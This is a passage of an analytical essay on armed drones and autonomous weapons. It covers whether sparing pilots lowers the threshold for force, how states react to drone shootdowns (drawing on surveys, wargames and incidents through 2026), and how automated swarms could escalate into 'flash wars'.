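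A will demand more, but B can avoid war by conceding. B has a 0.4 chance of winning and faces costs of 0.2, so it can expect only 0.2 from fighting and would do better to give A a share of 0.55 and keep 0.45. Before A had drones, both states preferred any share for A between 0.4 and 0.8 to war. With drones, the range narrows to between 0.55 and 0.8, but both still prefer any share within it to war. In this model, lowering A's costs of war leads A to demand more and leaves B with less, but does not by itself cause them to fight.

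Bargaining can fail because B may not know how much A's costs have fallen. Nobody can be sure how well new drones will work, and every government claims to be ready to fight. B can offer 0.55, which A will accept whatever its costs, or 0.4, which A will accept only if its costs are still 0.2. If B thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they are, the lower offer is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48 to B, more than the 0.45 it would keep by offering 0.55. B therefore makes the lower offer, and if A's costs have fallen, A rejects it and goes to war.

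B may also prefer to fight now if A's fleet is growing so fast that A's chance of winning will soon be 0.9. B can expect −0.1 from a later war and will have to accept almost any terms. A may promise not to use this advantage, but nobody can hold it to the promise.

Most American drone strikes outside declared wars have hit armed groups with which the United States was not bargaining, so the model is simpler for them. If a strike costs a government 0.2, it attacks only targets it values at more than 0.2. If drones cut the cost to 0.05, it also attacks targets worth between 0.05 and 0.2, and those strikes are extra uses of force that drones cause. For targets worth more than 0.2, drones replace crewed aircraft or commandos. How much extra force drones cause depends on how many real targets lie between the two costs.

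### What the public supports

In polls that Kreps reviewed in 2014, between 48 and 83 percent of Americans supported drone strikes. In her own experiment, support fell when people read that the strikes might kill civilians or hit people who were not confirmed fighters. But someone who approves of a drone strike might also have approved of a strike by a piloted bomber, so polls about drones alone cannot show whether sparing pilots lowers the threshold for using force.

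Walsh and Schulzke gave 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population, a mock news story about a planned US attack on al-Qaeda camps in Yemen. Depending on the version, the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers. A majority supported the attack in every case. The odds that a reader would give it the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones, while support for drones and crewed aircraft was equal. A second sample of 1,202 people recruited online gave similar results. Readers expected more American deaths with paratroopers but about the same chance of success and the same harm to civilians, which suggests that fear of losing soldiers explains the difference.

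Even that modest gap may come from how the researchers posed the question. Readers who learn that commanders have chosen drones may infer that the mission is too dangerous for soldiers. In three further experiments, McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, led readers to believe that the choice between drones and ground troops had depended on the weather, and the difference in support disappeared.

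In 2022, 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany read versions of the Yemen story with their own country as the attacker. Average support for the attack on a seven-point scale was 3.77 with paratroopers and 4.00 with drones. A reminder that drones put no soldiers at risk made readers expect fewer military deaths but hardly changed their support.

Walsh and Schulzke also tested the moral hazard claim. About 1,150 people read about a plan to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, again with drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. In half of the stories, the US defence secretary admitted that alternatives, such as sending the Iraqis weapons, would probably work. This cut support by 10 to 20 percentage points for every type of attack, and by about as much for drones as for the others. This is evidence against the claim. If drones tempted people into needless wars, readers of the drone story should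 not have cared about the alternatives.

These results weaken the claim that voters will approve any war fought by drone. They are weaker evidence about leaders, who may fear a backlash that would never come. Walsh and Schulzke cite several studies that found American officials overestimate the public's sensitivity to casualties. A president who shares that belief will still find it easier to send drones than pilots. The experiments also measure support before anyone has died, whereas public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as deaths mounted. Drones may therefore do more to prolong campaigns than to start them, as in Pakistan, where American strikes continued for more than a decade.

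### What officers and presidents choose

Officers react to the weapon much more strongly than the public does. In *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) asked 78 American military officers at two Air Force colleges whether they would advise attacking a hostile state's chemical weapons plant. He told them that the enemy had a 50 percent chance of attacking the American force and that the mission had a moderate chance of success. He put the same question to 303 members of the public, then asked another 1,609 whether they approved of the plan. For this last group he also varied the chance of success.

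| Who answered | Ground troops | Crewed aircraft | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78 officers: would launch | 8% | 31% | 63% |
| 303 members of the public: would launch | 61% | 52% | 57% |
| 1,609 members of the public: approve, success likely | 53% | 61% | 77% |
| 1,609 members of the public: approve, success unlikely | 16% | 20% | 40% |

The officers' answers are the best experimental support for the threshold argument, because most of those asked about drones approved a mission that a clear majority of the other group rejected when it required pilots. Each group had only about 26 officers, though, so the true share willing to launch a drone could be anywhere from 43 to 80 percent. A third of the officers in the drone group cited the low risk to American forces. Others in that group refused because they doubted that the strike would work or feared how the enemy would respond.

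In the larger public survey, the chance of success mattered more than the weapon. A drone attack that would probably fail was less popular than a ground attack that would probably work. Support was still 16 to 20 points higher for drones than for crewed aircraft, but Walsh and Schulzke found no such gap in their Yemen scenario. The militants in that scenario probably could not shoot back at aircraft, so pilots were nearly as safe as drone operators. This suggests that the lack of a crew matters most against an enemy with air defences, which is also where slow drones do worst.

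Lin-Greenberg also ran a wargame in which seven teams, mostly of military personnel, planned a reconnaissance flight along a hostile border, using a crewed MC-12, a Predator drone with similar sensors, or both. Six teams sent only the drone, and the seventh sent both aircraft. "Don't risk a life, send unmanned," one naval officer advised. Some teams worried that a captured crew would be shown on television, and two pointed out that a downed crew would need a dangerous rescue. The American F-15E crew downed in Iran in 2026 needed such a rescue. Because every team had to plan a flight, the game shows that officers prefer drones but not whether drones lead them to fly more missions.

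*Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2017) uses the language of George W. Bush and Barack Obama to estimate how willing each was to take risks during the war in Afghanistan. A summary of this research in Political Violence at a Glance, *How Will Trump Wage War*, describes Obama as averse to risk and therefore reliant on drones, and Bush as readier to send crewed aircraft. Drone strikes rose from around 50 under Bush to more than 500 under Obama. But Obama also had many more armed drones available, and comparing only two presidents cannot separate the effect of temperament from that of supply.

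### More conflicts, but milder ones

Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) combines these experiments with historical cases. His "moral hazard effect" is a version of the threshold argument that historians can test. He predicts that governments with drones will start more military operations during disputes. He also claims that the resulting incidents rarely escalate, because a government that loses only a machine feels less need to retaliate. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes his forecast of "more but milder conflicts". The forecast of more conflicts rests on cases where a state with drones did something it had avoided doing with pilots, while the forecast that they will be milder rests on how states react to losing drones.

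Iran and Pakistan are a good example because the two states and the border stayed the same while the aircraft changed. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft that could have photographed Pakistani territory but rarely sent them across the border. After building up a drone fleet, it sent drones across several times in 2017, until Pakistani fighters shot one down deep inside the country that June. Lin-Greenberg says only that drones "may have" enabled the flights, since Iran could also have had a new reason to photograph the area.

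After the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and put its pilot, Gary Powers, on trial, the United States stopped sending crewed aircraft deep into Soviet airspace. A few years later it began sending reconnaissance drones over China. According to Schleusener's account of the book, both superpowers used drones for flights that would have been politically untenable with crews. Israel has similarly used drones for routine operations against Syria and Hezbollah that go beyond a warning but stop short of a major attack.

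Schleusener also lists Azerbaijan's 2020 war, but it is a poor example of the moral hazard effect. Drones gave Azerbaijan more options, yet about 2,900 of its soldiers died in the 44-day war. Its government was willing to accept those losses, so the prospect of a painless war does not explain its decision to fight.

MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg as saying that the remote revolution "does not suggest that drones prevent war". Whether the trade-off he describes is worthwhile depends on how many extra operations drones cause and how many large wars they avert. Nobody has those numbers, and a single large war could do more harm than hundreds of small strikes.

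### Extra missions or replacements

The historical record includes only strikes that took place. To test whether sparing pilots makes leaders readier to use force, researchers would have to know which of those strikes a government without drones would have carried out some other way.

Good Authority, a political science site, says that nobody can prove that drones lower the threshold for using force, but that the circumstantial evidence is suggestive. Between 2011 and 2013, American officials said they preferred capturing terrorists to killing them, but US forces tried to capture prominent terrorists three times and carried out 200 drone strikes, which killed an estimated 1,000 people, including 86 civilians. It is hard to believe that the United States would have sent commandos on 200 raids instead, though it might have used cruise missiles or crewed jets for some of the strikes, as it had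 before. In a piece published by CNAS (2018), someone who had attended government meetings on drones recalled thinking that drones offered options where there had been none, or none so simple.

In other wars drones clearly replaced crewed aircraft. The United States sent crewed jets as well as Reapers against Iran in 2026 and accepted that pilots might die, so the Reapers spared some crews but did not cause the war. Bombing could also be safe for the attacker before armed drones. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 without losing anyone to enemy fire. Walsh and Schulzke conclude that attackers avoid casualties by fighting enemies who cannot shoot back, whether or not there is a pilot on board.

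Leaders may also choose drones for minor missions and keep crews for important ones. In 2011 Obama sent commandos rather than a drone after Osama bin Laden because he wanted proof of the result. If leaders do choose this way, it is hard to compare drone incidents with crewed ones, since drone incidents may stay small because little was at stake. The pattern would still be consistent with the threshold argument, because a government that uses force over trivial matters when it would otherwise have done nothing has a low threshold by definition.

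The operator's safety does not benefit the people under attack. In the bargaining example, drones cut A's costs from 0.2 to 0.05 and left B's unchanged. If drones are more accurate than the weapons they replace, each strike may kill fewer civilians, but extra strikes kill people who would otherwise have lived. Defenders of drones often compare the civilian toll in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, which critics put at up to about 800, with the 66,000 civilians who died in Iraq between 2004 and 2009. The Iraq figure covers killings by all sides in an occupation and a civil war, so it is a poor guide to what would have happened in Pakistan without drones.

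Leaders can also underestimate a war's casualties. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues from history that when evenly matched states fight for survival, each escalates until the war needs huge numbers of people. Ukraine fits this description, since it makes millions of drones a year and still depends on infantry to hold its trenches. If this is right, a government could enter a war because it expected drones to keep casualties low, then suffer heavy losses. Such a mistake lowers the threshold for using force as much as a real reduction in casualties would, because leaders decide based on the casualties they expect.

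### What autonomy adds

Remote control already keeps pilots out of danger, so the main effect of autonomy is to increase the number of aircraft a state can use at once. Each Reaper in flight needs a pilot and a sensor operator, so 200 people can fly 100 at a time. If one person could supervise ten autonomous aircraft, the same 200 people could direct 2,000. A leader could then order a large campaign without calling up reservists or asking parliament for more troops, two steps that often give opponents a chance to object.

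Autonomy may matter even more on the ground. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, the public preferred drones to ground troops but not to crewed aircraft. Remotely piloted drones mostly replace aircraft, but Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider autonomous machines that would replace soldiers in most combat roles. If such machines could take and hold a town, they would remove the casualties that voters seem to mind most. No army has machines that can do this at scale.

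Autonomy also reduces the number of people who know about a strike. A remotely flown strike involves pilots, sensor operators and analysts, any of whom may object or talk to a journalist. Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect fewer people to know about secret campaigns as machines take over these jobs, and they want independent observers in the command centres. Schleusener proposes that the authority for semi-autonomous attacks should lapse unless Congress renews it every two years, and that the military should record the name of the person who decided on each attack. Both proposals aim to replace the political resistance that the risk to soldiers' lives used to create.

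Leaders also have reasons to hesitate over autonomous weapons. A machine that attacks the wrong ship could drag its owner into a war, and a government that cannot predict what its weapons will do may see more risk in using them. This reason for caution will weaken as the weapons become more reliable, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not expect better engineering to solve the problem.

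## Whether losing or shooting down a drone leads to war

If leaders use force more readily when no pilot is at risk, there will be more clashes. Whether there are also more wars depends on how often clashes escalate, which depends largely on how governments react when an enemy shoots down one of their aircraft.

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied having lost an aircraft and took no visible action. The next month Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and its pilot died. Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, sent warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean, imposed sanctions and moved to stop Russian tourists from visiting Turkey.

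### Remote-controlled restraint

Lin-Greenberg (2022) opens *Wargame of Drones* with these two incidents and calls his explanation "remote-controlled restraint". He argues that a government that loses a drone has less need to weaken its rival, and feels less anger, than one that loses a crew.

The first half of the argument is that governments calculate their response. They retaliate partly to prevent the next attack, either by destroying the weapon that fired or by showing that attacks will bring harm in return. They usually try to match the harm they have suffered, because going further risks a bigger reply. A lost machine is a small harm, so a protest may be enough, and voters are less likely to demand more. The other half is that deaths and captured crews make people angry, and angry people accept greater risks to punish someone.

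A drone's owner can also hide the loss more easily, because there is no prisoner to bring home or family to inform. During the Cold War the United States generally refused to acknowledge its lost drones, even when a rival paraded the wreckage through its own capital. By contrast, when North Korea shot down a crewed American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States mobilised a large force, though it did not attack.

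The theory predicts that a state may still react to the loss of a drone, but more mildly than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book adds that drones gather intelligence that can prevent a crisis, and that an attack by drone offends the target's honour less than an attack by a crewed aircraft.

### The wargames

To test the theory, Lin-Greenberg ran seven short wargames at Harvard and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in the autumn of 2017. The 28 players all had military experience. He divided them at random into teams of three to five, each playing a planning cell at an American air headquarters, and gave them 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

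All the teams read about a border dispute between Dakastan, an American ally, and its neighbour Katunia, both fictional Central Asian countries. A Katunian missile had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

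None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended a military strike. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one army officer said. One team moved future flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted to go to the United Nations, threaten sanctions and give later drones a fighter escort. A third sent a formal protest, raised the alert level of American forces and flew another reconnaissance mission. The fourth chose a show of force near the border. It had first agreed to destroy the missile site but changed its mind for fear of escalation, according to Lin-Greenberg's thesis.

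All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. Two of them also sent troops into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this was illegal and might lead to more fighting. The third chose to hit a single missile launcher from friendly airspace, overruling a member who wanted to move forces into position first and shoot only if Katunia did not back down.

The players' discussions support the theory's claims about calculation better than its claims about emotion. In both sets of games, players mostly discussed how to prevent the next attack without starting a war. Teams that lost drones worried about looking weak more than Lin-Greenberg had expected. Only two of the three teams that lost a crew showed a wish to punish Katunia.

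Even with only seven games, chance is an unlikely explanation for the split. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that all three would end up in the crewed group is 1 in 35. The games are much less informative about how often teams would strike after losing a drone. Even if half of all such teams would strike, there would be about a 6 percent chance that all four in the games would decline.

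The scenario limits the result more than the number of games does. All the players were American, and none was an elected politician. The games ended after one move, before Katunia could respond, so they could not show whether the two sides would go on to escalate. The drone was unarmed and over friendly territory. Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Game of Drones*, warns that wargames "are not predictive".

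### Surveys of officers and the public

The crew always died in the wargames, so the results cannot separate the effect of losing a crewed aircraft from the effect of four deaths. A survey of 158 American military officers separated the two with a scenario in which a rival shoots down either a drone or a crewed aircraft whose pilot dies, is captured or is rescued. The officers chose among five responses: nothing, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

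Lin-Greenberg's thesis gives more detailed results for the 78 officers and 1,609 members of the public whose views on launching attacks were covered in the previous section. He told them that a rival had shot down either a U-2 spy plane or a Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, in international airspace. The table combines the public's answers for strong and weak rivals.

| What the United States lost | Officers: show of force or strike | Officers: strike | Public: show of force or strike | Public: strike |
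|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, pilot killed | 81% | 57% | 47% | 27% |
| Aircraft, pilot captured | 68% | 26% | 50% | 21% |
| Aircraft, pilot rescued | 53% | 32% | 36% | 16% |
| Drone | 37% | 21% | 20% | 8% |

Each group of officers had only about 20 people, so the difference in support for a strike between the rescued-pilot and drone cases is only two officers. The same gap among the public is much more reliable because those groups had about 400 people each. A pilot's mere presence seems to matter, perhaps because firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill.

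One officer in five still wanted to bomb the missile site over the loss of a drone, although no wargame team did. The scenarios differed, but group discussion may also have restrained the teams. Discussion led one team to drop its plan for a strike. A president who decides quickly and alone might not have that check.

### Shootdowns from 2015 to 2025

The two Turkish incidents of 2015 are the closest thing to a natural experiment, since they involved the same two governments only a month apart, and they fit the theory well. One weakness of the comparison is that Russia could disown the drone. But even after losing the jet, Russia did not attack Turkey itself.

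The same pattern held between Iran and Pakistan. Iran made no public comment when it lost a drone over Pakistan in June 2017, although its officials had publicly threatened to strike Pakistani territory a month earlier, after militants based there attacked Iranian security forces.

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone cost $130 million, more than an F-35A does now. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian radar and missile sites, then said he had called them off ten minutes before they were due because they might kill about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. Trump said "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The outcome and his explanation fit the theory that losing a drone is less likely to lead to war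 than losing a crewed aircraft, but the strikes would have gone ahead without his last-minute decision.

In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it, and the drone was lost. The United States protested, released video of the encounter and resumed its flights. This also fits the idea that states respond with restraint when they lose a drone, though Washington had strong reasons to avoid a fight with Russia whatever kind of aircraft it had lost.

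The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is harder to classify. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck sites in Pakistan on 7 May, and Pakistan shot down several Indian jets. Both countries then used drones against each other on a larger scale than any two nuclear-armed states had before. Pakistan claimed to have destroyed 77 Indian drones, while India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 in one night. Neither government publicly treated its own lost drones as a reason to strike back, which fits the view that losing a drone does not in itself provoke retaliation. But India cited Pakistan's drone attacks, among other attacks, when it hit Pakistani air bases on 10 May. Pakistan attacked Indian bases the same day, and a ceasefire followed within hours.

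Lost jets did not have the effect that the wargames would suggest either. India said all its pilots had returned, and it waited three days before attacking the air bases. In 2019, when Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, India reportedly threatened missile strikes, and Pakistan released him. The capture of a pilot may escalate a crisis more than the loss of the aircraft. Lin-Greenberg says that drones add "rungs" to the escalation ladder, the imagined series of steps from a protest to all-out war. In May 2025 the extra rungs may have let both governments show resolve at a lower level, or may have helped them climb to the air base attacks, and the record supports either reading.

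On the night of 9 September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down up to four of them, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian ones in allied airspace since the 2022 invasion. Poland called for consultations with its allies, and NATO moved more air defences east. Russia denied having aimed at Poland and did not retaliate for the lost drones. Later that month three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace, and NATO jets intercepted them without trying to shoot them down. MIT News also contrasts the two responses. The Polish case is consistent with the view that shooting down drones need not lead to war, though many of the drones were cheap decoys that Russia would have lost anyway.

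### Incidents in 2026

The war between the United States and Iran has produced many more shootdowns. On 8 June, during a shaky ceasefire, an American Apache helicopter went down off Oman. According to The Straits Times' *US military launches new strikes on Iran after helicopter downing* (2026), a US official said an Iranian one-way attack drone had brought it down, and an uncrewed navy boat rescued both crew members. Trump first said the incident "wasn't a big deal" because the pilot was fine, but the next day he ordered strikes on Iran. American forces hit several air defence and radar systems around the Strait of Hormuz, according to an Axios report cited in AFP's *US strikes Iran after Apache helicopter downing*.

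The response resembles the survey's result for rescued pilots, since the United States used force over a crewed aircraft even though nobody had died. But there is no clear drone case to compare it with. Iran kept shooting down Reapers, but it claimed one of them during a round of American strikes in July, according to ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026). Because the two sides were already exchanging fire, outsiders cannot tell which strikes, if any, were a response to a lost drone.

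Other incidents that June fit less well. Hilotin reports in *US forces shoot down 4 Iranian drones, strike radar sites* that American forces shot down four Iranian drones and also struck radar sites on the ground. Shooting down the drones did not end the clash, and the American strikes on the radar sites widened it.

Incidents in Europe have been frequent but so far contained. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones strayed into Finland and the Baltic states during 2026, and that at least four more drones entered Baltic airspace on the night before 11 November. On 20 November three Russian missiles flew into Polish airspace. A few days later Poland authorised its forces to shoot down a Russian drone but held fire when it turned east, according to *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*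 (Vivdych, 2026). On 1 December NATO's secretary general said that members still disagree about whether to shoot down drones and missiles over Ukraine itself, according to *Nato-lande er uenige om nedskydning af droner over Ukraine* (B.T., 2026). If members did shoot them down, NATO would destroy far more Russian aircraft, all of them uncrewed, and this would test Russia's restraint much more than four drones over Poland did.

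### More incidents, each less dangerous

Whether more but milder clashes add up to fewer wars is a matter of multiplication:

expected wars = number of incidents × chance that each one becomes a war.

Suppose two rivals with only crewed aircraft would have ten serious incidents over some period, each with a 5 percent chance of leading to war. With drones, they would have forty incidents. These figures are invented, and only the comparison matters.

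| Aircraft involved | Incidents | Chance that each leads to war | Expected wars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| Drones | 40 | 1% | 0.4 |
| Drones | 40 | 1.25% | 0.5 |
| Drones | 40 | 2% | 0.8 |

Replacing crewed aircraft with drones lowers the expected number of wars only if the risk of war per incident falls by a larger factor than the number of incidents rises. Here incidents rise fourfold, so the risk must fall from 5 percent to below 1.25 percent. Drones would therefore lower the expected number of wars if the risk were 1 percent, but raise it if the risk were 2 percent.

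The condition is stricter if drones add to crewed flights instead of replacing them. If five of the ten crewed incidents still happen alongside the forty drone incidents, the total at a 1 percent risk per drone incident is 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.65, which is worse than having no drones. Because drones prevent only five crewed incidents in this case, the risk per drone incident would have to be below about 0.6 percent for them to lower the total.

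Researchers can roughly count the drone incidents that a government admits or an enemy films. Nobody knows how many crewed incidents would have happened instead, and the chance that either kind leads to war is very uncertain. The surveys give a crude estimate of how much lower the risk is with drones. Officers were 2.7 times as likely to want a strike after a pilot's death as after the loss of a drone, and the public was 3.3 times as likely. If the risk of war per incident fell only that much, a fourfold rise in incidents would outweigh the reduction. But a limited strike is not a war, and the gap could widen or narrow later in a crisis.

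Wars rarely start this way, so researchers cannot settle the probabilities from history either. During the Cold War the Soviet Union and China shot down dozens of American military aircraft outside combat zones, the best known of them crewed, and none of these incidents led to war. If each had carried a 5 percent risk, 40 of them would have passed without a war only 13 percent of the time, so 5 percent is probably too high. The lower the risk per crewed incident, the lower the risk per drone incident must be to offset more frequent incidents. If the crewed risk is 2 percent and incidents quadruple, the drone risk has to be under 0.5 percent. Even to rule out a drone risk of 2 percent with the usual statistical confidence, researchers would need about 150 comparable incidents in a row without a war.

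The evidence supports the claim that states react more mildly to losing a drone, but it cannot show that this makes up for the extra incidents. The publisher of Lin-Greenberg's book overstates the evidence when it says that his findings "conclusively prove" drones to be far less destabilising than critics argue. Lin-Greenberg himself describes the trends as "probabilistic rather than deterministic".

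### What could make the balance worse

Restraint may invite more shootdowns, because a government that expects no retaliation has less reason to hold its fire. Lin-Greenberg tested this by giving the 78 officers a scenario in which an armed enemy aircraft approached a coalition base and ignored radio calls. Of those told it was a drone, 51 percent said they would shoot it down, compared with 10 percent of those told it was a crewed attack jet. Iran made a similar choice in 2019. A Revolutionary Guards commander said that a crewed American patrol plane with 35 people on board had been flying near the Global Hawk, and that Iran had chosen not to fire at it.

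The two effects multiply. Going by the officers' answers, ten intrusions by crewed jets would lead to about one shootdown, and forty by drones to about twenty. If the danger of war comes mainly from shootdowns, shooting down a drone would have to be less than a twentieth as dangerous as shooting down a crewed jet for drones to carry less risk of war overall. Lin-Greenberg accepts that states may fire at drones more readily but argues that the muted response to a drone's loss still keeps escalation under control.

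Lin-Greenberg concedes that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response once they weaken a country's ability to operate, which would happen sooner to a country with few drones. The United States has lost more than a quarter of its Reapers since February 2026, and a state with six TB2s would reach that share by losing two. The wargames tested a single loss, after which one team threatened to use force if it happened again.

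A drone attack that kills people can provoke a stronger response than the shooting down of a drone. In January 2024 a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and five days later the United States bombed more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The lack of a pilot on the attacking side did not soften the response. Attacks on property can also provoke retaliation. In late June 2026 the United States struck Iran over a drone attack on a cargo ship, a week after the two countries had agreed to extend their ceasefire, according to CBS News' *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship*. The argument that drones encourage restraint therefore applies best to surveillance flights, not to one-way attack drones.

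A rival may also misread what a drone is for. A reconnaissance flight can look like the start of an attack, and nobody on board can answer the radio or signal from the cockpit. In the survey about the approaching aircraft, 23 of the 39 officers who faced a drone cited hostile intent or the need to defend the base, compared with 14 of the 39 who faced a jet. One officer suggested the jet's pilot might be having radio problems.

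A drone's owner may be as hard to identify as its purpose. In the November incident over Lithuania, NATO jets held fire near the city of Kaunas, then tried twice to destroy the drone and failed, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). A military official thought it might have gone astray during a Ukrainian attack on Russia, so NATO may have been shooting at a friendly country's aircraft. Later that month Latvia sent an interceptor after another intruder without establishing where it had come from, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026). Even in the Apache case, it was unknown whether the Iranian drone had hit the helicopter on purpose, and the American military had said only that the crash was under investigation, according to ABC13 Houston's *US says it has begun strikes against Iran* (2026).

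Agreed rules could reduce this kind of error, but the existing ones were written for crewed ships and aircraft. The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in 1972 on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* (2024), the Russian fighter's conduct over the Black Sea in 2023 would have broken that agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed.

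## Speed, error and clashes between machines

Governments usually show restraint when they lose a drone, but only if someone has time to choose it. If software responds automatically, two forces could be fighting before either government knows that anything has happened.

### How a false alarm becomes a battle

Suppose two countries in a crisis each keep a swarm of armed drones on their own side of a border. Both let the software return fire without asking, because the enemy could destroy a drone that waits for permission. A clash might then go like this:

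1. Sunlight glints off a drone in swarm B, and swarm A's software classes the flash as a missile launch.
2. Swarm A fires at that drone.
3. Swarm B's software detects a real attack and returns fire.
4. Swarm A's sensors now pick up real missiles, which seem to confirm the original mistake, and it fires at more targets.
5. Supervisors on both sides receive an alert, and each sees the other side shooting.

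The sun glint example comes from Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), which adds that a sudden move by the other side or a malfunction could have the same effect.

If the software takes half a second to return fire and a supervisor needs ten seconds to understand the alert and order a halt, the swarms will have exchanged 20 replies by then. Whether this escalates into a battle depends on how many shots each side fires back. If A fires two shots for every one it receives and B fires one, the number of shots doubles with each round of two replies, so a single shot grows to about a thousand after ten rounds. If each side fires only half as many shots as it receives, the exchange dies out almost at once.

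Whether the battle grows depends on the product of the two ratios. If A is cautious and fires half as many shots as it receives, but B fires three times as many as it receives, the battle still grows because 0.5 × 3 is 1.5, which is more than 1. Neither side knows the other's ratio, so neither can be sure that its own restraint is enough.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends this mechanism to a global war, in which each automated response crosses another country's hard-coded red line. This could happen only if governments automated their decisions far beyond border patrols and nobody could switch the systems off in the days or weeks the war would take.

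### Why armed forces would accept the risk

Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, belong to a group that campaigns for limits on military robots. They argue that speed will push people out of the decision. A remotely flown drone has to wait for a signal to travel both ways and a person to think. People can still direct the general course of a battle with that delay, but when two swarms fight at close range, a few seconds may mean defeat.

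During the Cold War, early-warning systems in the United States and the Soviet Union several times falsely reported nuclear attacks. Sunlight on clouds caused one false alarm, and a training tape loaded by accident caused another. People had time to catch these errors because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours. Swarms operating close to each other would not leave that time. Neither side could test its swarm against the other's beforehand. Altmann and Sauer do not expect this kind of escalation against an enemy that has no autonomous weapons.

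In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would let machines decide only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber warfare. But he conceded that a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines" might force it to reconsider.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, think fear matters as well as speed. They expect the riskiest automation in countries that doubt they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. They also separate accidental escalation, where a state did not mean to act at all, from inadvertent escalation, where it meant to act but did not know it was crossing the other side's red line. In the swarm example, A's first shot is accidental, and B's programmed reply is inadvertent escalation if it hits something A's government considers untouchable. They point out that automation can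 also give leaders more time in a crisis by processing warnings faster. Automating the search for information may therefore reduce the danger created by automating the shot.

Vision of Humanity cites the 900 strikes that American forces made in the first 12 hours of the 2026 war with Iran as a sign that campaigns already run at machine speed. The number of strikes is weak evidence for this, because planners can choose the targets for an opening attack weeks in advance.

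### How far the stock-market comparison holds

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell about 9 percent, mostly within minutes, then recovered most of the loss. A large automated sell order had hit an unsettled market, and high-speed trading programs passed the contracts back and forth while prices fell. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who works at the think tank CNAS, used this "flash crash" in his book *Army of None* (2018) to argue that autonomous weapons could accidentally start a "flash war". The comparison has become standard, and *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), repeats it.

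Altmann and Sauer give a simpler example from 2011, when the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million because two sellers used software that set each price from the other's. One seller charged 0.998 times the rival's price and the other 1.27 times, so the price rose by about 27 percent each round. At that rate, a $40 book would pass $23 million after 56 rounds. Both rules were sensible on their own. The arithmetic is the same as in the swarm example, and it shows that an exchange between machines can run out of control without a malfunction.

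The comparison with the market is weaker here, because a clash between armed machines would be harder to stop and to reverse. A five-second trading pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped to stop the 2010 crash, but as Altmann and Sauer note, no authority above governments can impose a pause on two armies. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, whereas nobody can undo a missile strike.

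In other respects, a clash between swarms would be easier to contain than the market crash. Trading programs can buy and sell without limit, but a swarm runs out of missiles and drones. The machines near the border could destroy each other in a few minutes, but reinforcements would take longer to arrive, and in most armed forces a person would have to send them. Many trading firms switched off their programs during the crash, which left fewer buyers and made prices fall further, whereas a swarm that stops shooting usually calms a fight. The most likely result is therefore a violent local clash rather than an instant war. Leaders would then have to respond to losses that nobody ordered, and they would be under far more pressure to retaliate if people had died.

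### Wargames and simulations

In 2020 Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study built around a wargame. The game was set in a future East Asia where China was dominant, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had autonomous weapons. The fullest public summary of the players' moves comes from Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

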